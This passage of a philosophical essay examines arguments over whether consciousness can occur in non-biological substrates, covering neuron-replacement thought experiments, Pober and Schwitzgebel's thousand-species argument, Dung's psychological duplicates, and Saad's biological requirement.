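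The panpsychist can answer that a world with one sort of particle is simpler. Sebastián thinks she can't dismiss Marta's world so easily, because he holds that evidence doesn't support a hypothesis if the same evidence is found in some relevant world where the hypothesis is false. This is too strict, since a positive result on a good medical test supports a diagnosis even though some healthy people test positive. But he is right that our evidence would be the same in either world and so can't favour one over the other. The panpsychist can still believe, on grounds of simplicity, that organisational invariance is true in our world. But she can no longer say that an unnoticed change of experience is absurd, because she has to admit that it would happen to Marta.

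Sebastián also reports why Chalmers came to prefer the fading argument. Research on change blindness led Chalmers to concede that the switching argument is "something less than a reductio". In a later discussion he added that dancing qualia involve only momentary errors, which the massive switching in the brain could explain, while fading qualia involve huge errors that never stop. Sebastián answers that one can leave Marta connected to the blank circuit, and she will go on believing that she has a terrible headache for as long as it stays connected.

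### A thousand species

All these difficulties arise because the case rests on exact duplicates. Several philosophers, including Pober and Schwitzgebel, have tried, without appealing to such duplicates, to show that experience could occur in other materials.

1. The universe contains at least a thousand different behaviourally sophisticated species.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
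3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.
4. So consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

They call a species behaviourally sophisticated if its members have roughly human abilities, whatever goes on inside them. For the first premise, they cite a survey in which the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. The premise would still be true even if that estimate were a billion times too high.

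The second premise is less demanding than it sounds. Two species have substantially different substrates if their basic chemical building blocks differ, for example if they use different amino acids. Life on Earth uses a set of twenty that is close to the best available, but researchers have found thousands of alternatives that would do as well in some respects. An alien could therefore satisfy the premise while having cells much like ours. Pober and Schwitzgebel expect larger differences too, since cells vary even among animals on Earth. Many molluscs, for example, have nerve fibres that both receive and send signals, whereas we mostly have separate fibres for each.

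The third premise rests on Pober and Schwitzgebel's Copernican principle. They say we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2 per cent of the sophisticated species were conscious, and less so if 20 per cent were. On the second figure, at least 200 of the thousand species have experiences. For all 200 to share our chemistry, at least a fifth of the sophisticated species in the universe would have to have it. Pober and Schwitzgebel find it unlikely that only species with our chemistry are conscious, because they see no reason to expect every species with another chemistry to lack some important ability.

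The numbers are far larger if we lower the standard of sophistication to animals as capable as fish or octopuses. If such animals eventually evolve on a million planets in each of a trillion galaxies, there are 10^18 such planets. It would be remarkable if experience occurred only on those that happened to use our chemistry. The problem remains that only conscious beings can find themselves to be conscious, but a critic who limits experience to our chemistry has to deny it to the animals on all the other planets.

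Pober and Schwitzgebel concede nearly everything that critics say against neuron replacement. They doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does, and they think it reasonable to doubt what a patient says halfway through the operation. They even grant that humanlike consciousness might depend on biological details that only cells very like our neurons could reproduce, but their claim is about consciousness of some kind, which need not be humanlike.

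The argument isn't vacuous, because its cases probably exist somewhere. It also doesn't depend on what makes laws about unbuilt systems true, since whatever has actually happened must be lawful. But the dispute about psychophysical laws still affects it, because someone who already has good reason to think that experience requires our chemistry will say that its Copernican assumption no longer applies.

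If the argument succeeds, it shows that experience exists in other materials, but not what that experience is like. It also doesn't cover computers, because the imagined species are all alive, even if some have silicon in their molecules. Someone could therefore accept the conclusion and still hold that only living things are conscious.

### What scientists would eventually say

Dung, in *Consciousness without biology*, argues directly about silicon. He grants that the laws of nature may not allow a machine to duplicate a brain down to the roles of single neurons. His examples are what he calls psychological duplicates, which are made of ordinary computer hardware, behave as people do in every situation, and share the coarser organisation of a human mind, such as the way it stores and processes information.

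His duplicates may be closer to Chalmers's isomorphs than they appear, since Chalmers's grain only has to be fine enough to fix behavioural dispositions. If behaviour means words and actions, and not tiny differences in timing, a psychological duplicate in the right state might meet that requirement. The thesis would then apply to some silicon systems, but a looser functional match also makes it harder to believe that the duplicate's experiences are exactly the same as the original's.

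In his first argument, Dung predicts that ordinary people who lived alongside psychological duplicates with human faces and skin would find the duplicates' consciousness as obvious as other people's. If more information would justify a belief, he says, we should already move towards it. But the duplicates would seem just as obviously conscious even if they felt nothing, so this reaction is no better as evidence than the report of a patient with a chip in her brain. Dung could reply that we trust the same reaction to other people, but other people also resemble us inside.

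Dung's second argument starts from the view that scientists should treat consciousness as a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature and isn't just a convenient label. They begin with rough measures in people, such as what someone says she saw and how well she can tell stimuli apart. They use each measure to correct the others, look for abilities that go together, infer what underlies them, and extend the method to babies, animals and finally machines. Dung imagines researchers who do this with unlimited time and make no mistakes. He argues that their conclusions would be true, and that one of them would be that psychological duplicates are conscious.

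He thinks they would reach this conclusion because a single mechanism shared by people and duplicates would explain the abilities of both. A biological theorist could propose a separate mechanism for each, but her theory would be more complicated. She could also accept the shared mechanism but say that consciousness is something else, which only the people have. Dung replies that this abandons the method, which identifies consciousness with whatever explains the abilities.

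He also answers researchers who would fail the duplicates for having no neocortex. If the duplicates had invented tests based on their own hardware, every human would fail. It would be more sensible to say that those tests don't apply to humans, and likewise that tests based on brains don't apply to the duplicates.

However, even unlimited research wouldn't settle the matter by observation, because the duplicates would behave the same way whether or not they were conscious. The imagined scientists have to judge theories by their simplicity, and the simplest theory doesn't always group similar things together. Jadeite and nephrite look alike, are both very tough and have both long been carved as jade, but mineralogists found that they are different minerals. Dung can reply that his duplicates share a mechanism with us as well as outward properties. A biological theorist will then ask whether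 the mechanism that produces talk about headaches is also the headache, which she disputed from the start.

Dung admits that his second argument fails if nothing could ever tell us whether consciousness requires biology. And if the laws of nature rule out psychological duplicates, he retreats to the claim that a machine could be conscious if such duplicates are possible. His case would then be in much the same position as Chalmers's. If both of his assumptions hold, silicon systems could have experience, but his conclusion leaves open whether a duplicate looking at a tomato would see it as we do.

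### Which link with biology matters

Saad tries to identify the claim that people on both sides of the debate over machine consciousness should be arguing about, without taking a side himself. If neuroscientists found a neural state that humans were in exactly when they had experiences, this wouldn't rule out conscious machines. The same people might also share a functional state that a machine could have, or a machine might be conscious because of some silicon state that no human has. Dung similarly argues that brain scans can't show whether consciousness requires biology if everyone scanned is biological.

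The claim that experiences are identical with biological states would rule out conscious machines, but Saad describes two weaker kinds of view that would also rule them out.

On hybrid views, experience depends partly on biology and partly on something else, such as a certain pattern of information processing. On tethering views, experience depends only on a non-biological factor, but the laws of nature allow that factor to arise only where there are biological states. One such view is that experience depends on functional organisation alone and that only a working brain can produce the right organisation.

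On all these views, the laws of nature don't allow anything to have an experience unless it has a biological state. Saad calls this the biological requirement. It doesn't cover machines that lack experience for an unrelated reason, such as having no soul. He doesn't defend the requirement, and he admits that it isn't a perfect guide. For instance, if an oracle told us that stars have experiences and that this has no bearing on machines, we would learn that the requirement is false but learn nothing about computers.

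The requirement can be true even if Chalmers is right about organisational invariance. On the tethering view, all isomorphs have the same experiences, but no machine is ever an isomorph. If Chalmers is wrong, the requirement can still be false, because a silicon system might have experiences that differ from those of its human isomorph. Knowing whether organisational invariance is true is therefore not enough to settle whether machines could be conscious.

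Saad's requirement, like the other two arguments, concerns whether a system has experience, not which experience it has. Some hybrid views concern both. On one, organisation fixes the similarities and differences among a person's colour experiences, and biology determines whether tomatoes look red or green to her. If experience of any kind needs that biological ingredient, this view rules out conscious machines. If another material could supply a different ingredient, a machine could be conscious and see every tomato as green. Neither a thousand alien species nor a perfect science of Dung's sort would obviously rule this out, so someone who cares about how red looks still has a reason to think about exact duplicates.
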